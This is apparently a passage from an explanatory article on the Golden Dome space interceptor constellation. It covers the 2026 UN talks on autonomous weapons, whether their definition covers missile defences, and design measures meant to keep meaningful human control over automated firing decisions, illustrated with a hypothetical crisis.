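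The parties to the convention met from 16 to 21 November. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The United States has long argued that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons, and has preferred voluntary commitments.

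Negotiators spent much of the final night on a few words. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text first specified a protocol, then an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and then an instrument of no stated kind. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the task was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold favours a treaty and holds both countries responsible, but his account of the last few hours is mostly about Russia.

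The agreement gives experts two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Løvold thinks the process gives the United States and Russia a veto over one. Both are right, because the experts may recommend a protocol, but a single government may then refuse it.

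In May 2026 Russia joined China in condemning Golden Dome, but six months later it resisted talks that might have restricted the programme's software. Russia may care more about keeping its own autonomous weapons free of new rules, or it may prefer to oppose weapons in orbit through separate talks on space.

### Would a Geneva agreement cover interceptors?

The experts' September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target. Under this definition, the system engages the target without intervention by a human operator and "in a way that results in loss of life". The definition doesn't name missile defences, and an interceptor fits some parts of it much better than others.

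A constellation easily satisfies the first part. The international lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that "operating together" could cover a loose network in which different sensors and computers contribute at different times. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that the weapon needed each of them to work. The group's chair said that the new phrase meant much the same, but Sari doubts it.

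On Sari's reading, tracking satellites and relay links could count as parts of the weapon. The database of expected launches perhaps could too, if the software checked it before firing. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review the legality of new weapons, and they might then have to include these components in the review. The United States hasn't joined that protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

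The definition also depends on what a system is capable of. A constellation that operators could switch to fully automatic would be capable of engaging a target without them, even while they were approving every shot. Guetlein's adjustable system would therefore meet this part of the definition in peacetime as well as in war.

The condition about loss of life is the main difficulty. An interceptor's intended target is an unmanned missile, and a government could argue that destroying one kills nobody. The opposite argument relies on the word "capable". The same interceptor could hit a crewed rocket or drop wreckage on a town, so it is capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. The grammar slightly favours this broader reading. But that reading would also cover nearly every automatic air defence system, and many of the governments that own them would probably resist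 it.

An earlier draft addressed this more directly. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, quotes a version that defined "lethal" as having the capacity to cause death and did not exclude a system because it was used to destroy objects. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a system that could "identify, select, and engage a target", with no mention of death in that phrase. A government that wants to exempt missile defences has a better argument under the September wording than under either draft.

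Being covered by the rule might change little in practice, because states already disagree about what human control requires. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that weapons may act autonomously within limits a person has authorised beforehand. It also rejected any need for constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. If that view prevailed, delegating authority to the constellation in advance would satisfy the rule.

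According to Human Rights Watch, the experts also narrowed the text from international law in general to international humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict. A constellation would operate mostly in peacetime. Its operators would have most reason to fear that it would shoot down the rocket of a country that wasn't at war with anyone, and a rule confined to armed conflict might not apply to that mistake.

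The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed firmer rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest, according to Anews. An interceptor aimed at missiles would not directly target people, but it could still be banned as unpredictable if nobody could explain or foresee how its software would classify a new rocket.

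Otherwise the restrictions that the ICRC recommended in 2021 would apply. These would limit the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which an autonomous weapon may operate. They would also require supervision that lets people intervene and switch the weapon off in time. A fleet that officers armed for five days against missiles from one region might meet the limits on area and duration, but its very short veto window would make the requirement for timely intervention much harder to meet.

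## How could people keep control of a system this fast?

Even when nobody has time to judge each shot, people can decide beforehand when and where the fleet may fire, stop it while it is operating, and find out afterwards what it did. Whether that amounts to control depends on the standard. Diplomats and lawyers usually ask for "meaningful human control", which requires people to understand, direct and answer for what a weapon does.

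In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turn this standard into two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The "tracing" condition requires that people can trace the system's actions to at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible.

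Neither condition requires a person to press a button. The Patriot crew that shot down the RAF Tornado launched the missile themselves, but tracking still failed. They wanted to stop missiles, but their computer was responding to a flight path that a landing aircraft could share. A fleet that fired by itself could meet the tracking condition if it held fire whenever its commanders would have wanted it to. One way to check is to change a single fact and see whether the fleet's behaviour changes. For example, it should stop firing if the crisis ends, and it should spare a rocket with a crew on board.

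### Narrowing the permission to fire

The simplest measure is to keep the interceptors physically disabled until a named leader declares an alert. If the fleet were armed five days a year, about 4.5 harmless launches a year would take place while it could fire, compared with 330 if it were always armed. Arming the fleet beforehand doesn't delay an engagement, but a surprise attack would find it disarmed, and the missiles' engines would probably stop before leaders had decided to arm it.

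An alert can also outlast its cause, because an official may think ending it is riskier than extending it. If permission to fire expires, someone has to decide to keep the fleet armed. Each interceptor's own clock would disarm it, so the expiry works even when no command can get through.

If each permission lasted 12 hours and officers renewed it every six, a break in communications of less than six hours would never disarm the fleet, and a break of more than 12 hours always would. An interceptor that lost contact and stayed armed for a month could see about 27 harmless launches worldwide. With the 12-hour limit, it would see less than one on average before its permission expired. An enemy could still disarm the fleet by jamming it for 12 hours, but that would give the defenders a long warning. An officer who has renewed the permission 30 times may also start renewing it out of habit, without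 looking at the evidence.

A limit by region would have saved Country B's rocket even though the notice was lost, because Country B had no part in the crisis. The software needs the missile's track anyway, and estimating the launch point from it takes almost no extra time. If the adversary launches 20 satellites a year, the fleet is armed for five days a year, and the error rate is one in 1,000, the limit would reduce false engagements from about one in 220 years to one in 3,650 years. The limit doesn't protect the adversary's own satellite launchers, which may be the most dangerous ones to hit by mistake. It would also let through a missile from a submarine outside the region.

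Limits on the number of targets and shots are harder to set. They are meant to contain a fault that makes the software misread every launch. A cap of two targets would contain it, but would also let through eight missiles in a real attack of ten. A cap of ten would have no effect during a five-day alert with only four or five harmless launches, because the faulty system could fire at all of them without reaching the cap.

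Timing separates attacks from harmless launches better, because an attacker has good reason to launch missiles together, while the harmless launches in this example come about a day apart. The fleet could engage whatever rises within ten minutes of its first shot, then stop until a person renewed its permission. One mistake would then be much less likely to be followed by three more. An attacker might fire a single missile as bait and hold the others back for ten minutes, but by then officers would know that the fleet was fighting and could decide whether to renew its permission.

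### Advance notice of civil launches

Governments already exchange some launch notices. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement from 2002, members are also supposed to announce space launches. China and North Korea have not joined the code.

A list of expected launches helps the software recognise a harmless rocket using more than its heat and motion, and checking the list adds almost no delay. But notices get lost, as Norway's did in 1995 and Country B's did in the example. Staff could confirm each notice, and during an alert a launch company could wait for that confirmation before launching. This would delay the launch rather than the defence. Some governments would resent waiting for an American reply, and many would not want to announce military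 satellites at all.

An enemy could use a false launch notice to disguise a missile, so the exemption should cover only a rocket that leaves the announced site at the announced time and keeps to the announced direction. Even a rocket that meets these conditions could be a missile, because a missile might follow the same path for the first minute.

### Arming, firing and calling back

In 2003, an order to ready Patriot launchers made one of them fire, and a US Navy F/A-18 was lost. This is a good argument for separating the controls for arming and firing. On a constellation, the arming command should unlock the interceptors but not be able to release them. A different person, with different codes, should give the order to fire. One confused officer could not then start the shooting, and an intruder would have to break into two systems. But if both people relied on the same false data, the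 second person would add very little protection.

CSIS's *The Golden Dome as a Service* suggests a commercial version of this split, in which companies could provide everything up to the shot and a government employee would decide whether to fire. Congress's ban on subscription-based interception is now an obstacle to this arrangement. The employee would also depend on the company for most of their information about the target.

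A separate order to fire uses up seconds during the engagement, unlike limits on time and place. According to The Cipher Brief's *Golden Dome billion dollar gamble*, Todd Harrison estimates that an interceptor would have roughly 150 seconds to strike, and that about 950 interceptors would keep at least one within range of a missile at all times. If a person took 30 of those seconds to decide, the fleet would need roughly 1,600 interceptors, allowing for the time each one spends accelerating.

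Designers could avoid most of this cost by asking for the decision while the interceptor is already flying. The software would send it off immediately, and it would steer aside at the end unless an officer had confirmed the attack. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 g, the time it needs to move 60 metres, about the length of a large rocket, is

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 60}{5 \times 9.8}} \approx 1.6 \text{ seconds}.$$

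An officer could therefore have more than two minutes instead of 30 seconds, with better tracking data arriving the whole time. An interceptor close to the missile would reach it sooner, but it could set off later.

This looks like the most promising way to keep a human in the loop in the boost phase, but it has drawbacks. Each false alarm would waste an expensive interceptor, and an enemy could set off false alarms on purpose to use up the fleet. The confirmation would have to reach a spacecraft that is accelerating hard, and an enemy might be jamming the signal. Rivals might see armed spacecraft leaving their orbits before anyone had decided to use them. Lawyers would have to settle whether sending off an interceptor counts as initiating fire under the 1987 law.

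A recall command withdraws permission to fire from every interceptor and turns back any that are in flight. It can stop unforeseen errors if somebody notices them in time. Operators have to practise it on the real satellites, because a laboratory test would not reveal a faulty receiver or an overloaded relay in orbit. If a practice recall reached 99 per cent of 1,900 interceptors within ten seconds, 19 would still be armed. If two interceptors were in range of a launch and failures were independent, there would be about a 98 per cent chance that both had received the command.

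Practising a recall in peacetime doesn't slow the system in an engagement. An actual recall removes the defence altogether, so an intruder who could forge the command would do as much damage as a jammer. The command needs strong authentication, but it shouldn't need as many approvals as arming does.

### Records and independent tests

A decision record can't prevent the first mistake, but it can help engineers to prevent the next one, and tracing would be very difficult without it. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* argues that a record should include at least:

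- what the system observed and how confident it was
- which options it had and how it scored them
- which version of the model was in use

With this information, an inquiry into Country B's rocket could tell whether the sensors had supplied poor data or the software had misread good data, and whether a recent update was involved. The article warns against having a second model write the explanation afterwards, because this produces "a plausible account rather than a true one".

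An interceptor destroys itself when it hits something, so it has to transmit its record before the collision or leave a copy on the module it separated from. Neither step needs to delay the shot. The satellites could send copies to an agency outside the programme to protect the record from tampering. Each entry could also include a code calculated from the previous entry, which would expose any later change. But the recorded scores would not explain why a trained model rated one answer above the others, and the government could still keep the whole record secret from Country B.

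Independent testers could find faults that no officer would spot in two minutes, but they need the power to block deployment. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports on whether new weapons work but cannot veto them. Aerospace America's *The R&D decisions that will shape the success of Golden Dome* says the director has repeatedly noted the limited capacity for testing complex networked defences as a whole.

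An attendee at the August 2025 industry day told Defense One that the Pentagon wanted companies to do more of their own testing and to show that it was rigorous. The Space Force has since chosen the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as an independent adviser on the interceptors, Defense Daily reports. The laboratory is meant to keep the companies' work consistent with one architecture, which is useful but much weaker than a right to refuse that work.

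If testers refused to approve the software, they would delay the programme by years. They would need about nine years to show that it errs on fewer than one in 1,000 launches, but less than a year, with about 300 error-free launches, to show that it errs on fewer than one in 100. At that weaker standard, a fleet armed all year against launches from anywhere could make more than three mistakes a year. If officers armed it for only five days a year against a country with 20 annual launches, it would make one mistake about every 365 years. Testers could therefore reasonably approve the software for narrow use long before general use, provided that officials could not widen the limits without asking them again.

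### Who decides that the threat has risen?

General Guetlein has not said who would judge that a threat had sped up enough to justify more automation. Gopalaswamy and Dant treat this as a question of authority, the kind that nuclear commanders have answered "through doctrine and law, not software". They also ask what the system would do with a track that looked like both a launch and debris.

The false alarm of November 1979 shows the danger of letting the warning system set the level of automation. Exercise data appeared on NORAD's screens as a missile attack, and officers determined that the alarm was false. If the level of automation had risen with the number of missiles on the screens, the same data would have taken the decision away from those officers. The evidence for raising the level should therefore come from a source other than the sensors that guide the interceptors, such as intelligence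 about an enemy's preparations.

An article in The Space Review proposes a named authority who can order, override and answer for automated decisions in an emergency, with the legal basis settled beforehand. The article is mainly about how software divides up satellite services such as bandwidth, but the idea also suits an armed fleet. A sensible rule would let any senior operator reduce the level of automation but allow only the named authority to increase it. This would cause some delay at the start of a fast-moving crisis, and an operator might reduce automation too readily.

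War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* argues more broadly that a boost-phase defence would turn crises into "faster, more automated, more mistake-prone events" and make nuclear war more likely. Arming the fleet only during alerts would avoid mistakes on quiet days but not during a crisis, when they are most dangerous, and a rival may see the arming itself as a threat. A government that accepts this objection would have to keep a human in the loop during a crisis too, or not build the fleet.

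### Has anyone bought the rules?

Gopalaswamy and Dant found no rule in the contract awards for connecting sensors to interceptors, so they conclude that the government "has not yet bought the decision".

Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said that Golden Dome's first large tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Companies are competing to write the software that would control the armed satellites. On 30 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that officials had dropped SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems from the software competition after its first milestone, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. In August Guetlein had expected all 12 companies to continue. SpaceX is still competing to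 build the interceptor.

The Pentagon is paying for software that could carry out a rule, but that doesn't settle what the rule should be. Joint Task Force Gold, a military unit of about 100 people, has been working out how the Golden Dome missile shield would operate, with help from some 300 people from companies and government agencies. In October 2026 the unit's deputy commander said "there's a lot we still have to figure out", according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). If officials wait until companies have designed the software to settle who has authority, they may find it can't enforce the limits they want.

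Loading such rules looks technically easy. Lockheed Martin says that in a simulated battle, its prototype battle manager for Guam took in pre-planned responses and airspace orders, examined hundreds of tracks and recommended what to do about them. ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Demos AI Battle Manager for Guam Defense* reports that the company demonstrated the software less than two months after the Army's request. The account of the software's performance is the company's own, and the software advised commanders rather than firing by itself.

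Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that the obstacle is the lack of a requirement rather than the lack of a contractor. The Missile Defense Agency and the Space Force could buy what is needed under existing contracts, but no company will pay to develop it while the programme might run out of money. They want officials to write the rules and practise them well before an attack, as Israel did for its automatic rocket warnings. Issuing a warning is different from firing, but the constellation could begin by issuing only warnings, with its interceptors disabled, until officials had seen how often the rules were wrong.

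### One crisis, from alert to stand-down

Suppose that Country A threatens to fire missiles at the United States, which has adopted all of these measures, including confirmation in flight:

| When | What happens | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, morning | Country A makes its threat | The president declares a five-day alert, limited to launches from Country A |
| Day 1, an hour later | A practice recall reaches 99 per cent of the fleet | A commander arms the interceptors for 12 hours |
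| Every six hours | The permission comes up for renewal | The commander renews it or lets it run out |
| Day 2 | Country B launches its satellite, and its notice goes missing | Nothing, because the fleet may not fire at launches from Country B |
| Day 3 | Country A launches a weather satellite without notice, and the software takes it for a missile | A duty officer withholds confirmation |
| Day 4 | Country A fires three missiles within a minute | The duty officer confirms the attack |
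| Day 4, ten minutes after the first shot | The fleet stops firing | The commander decides whether to renew the permission |
| Day 5 | Country A backs down | The president orders a recall |
| The following weeks | Investigators study the records | Independent testers decide whether anyone may arm this software again |

On day 3, the software has a track after 30 seconds and launches an interceptor. The officer has a little over two minutes to confirm the intercept. At the start of her shift, intelligence staff had shown her pictures of a satellite launcher on Country A's civil launch pad, and the track begins at that pad. She withholds confirmation, and the interceptor steers aside. The United States loses one interceptor because of the software's mistake, but it does not destroy someone else's satellite.

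She could do this only because she knew something the software didn't. If Country A had used a converted missile from a military base, she would have had little reason for doubt and would probably have confirmed the attack.

On day 4 she confirms the attack once and lets the software assign interceptors to the three missiles. The ground-based defences then engage any missiles that survive. If Country A jammed her confirmation, the interceptors would steer aside and all three missiles would survive the boost phase. A government that found this unacceptable could let interceptors attack when they lost contact, but it would then be unable to stop those interceptors.

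Nineteen interceptors don't acknowledge the recall on day 5. Their clocks will disarm them within 12 hours. Until then, the United States can ask Country A to postpone its launches, and the regional limit protects other countries' launches.

### Is this control in name only?

People make most of the decisions in this crisis before any missile launches. They would make all of them before launch if they delegated the authority to fire in advance and nobody had to confirm the decision during the missile's flight. Critics can fairly object that a person who sets limits for an unknown future launch has not judged the particular launch that the fleet destroys. On this view, advance rules let officials describe a machine's choice as their own. The Space Review accepts that at machine speed "governance is whatever was specified before the crisis", which a critic could read as admitting that nobody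 governs during the crisis.

The usual argument for setting limits beforehand is that a last-second decision is often worse, because an officer with a few seconds can do little more than agree with the software. The people who set the limits have time to think, and their choices make a large, measurable difference to how many harmless rockets are at risk. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, people can have real control without intervening at the moment of firing.

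The reply is persuasive when the permission is narrow and the people granting it understand what they are allowing. A president who armed the fleet for five days against one country, knowing the fleet's tested error rate, would meet the tracing condition quite well. A president who signed a permanent, worldwide permission that nobody had explained to him would not meet it, even though a human would have signed both orders.

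Tracking is harder to satisfy, because a rule can respond only to reasons that somebody thought of beforehand. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted his satellites partly because nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Officials could not turn that reason into a rule for an interceptor fleet, because the fleet is meant to stop attacks of one to ten missiles.
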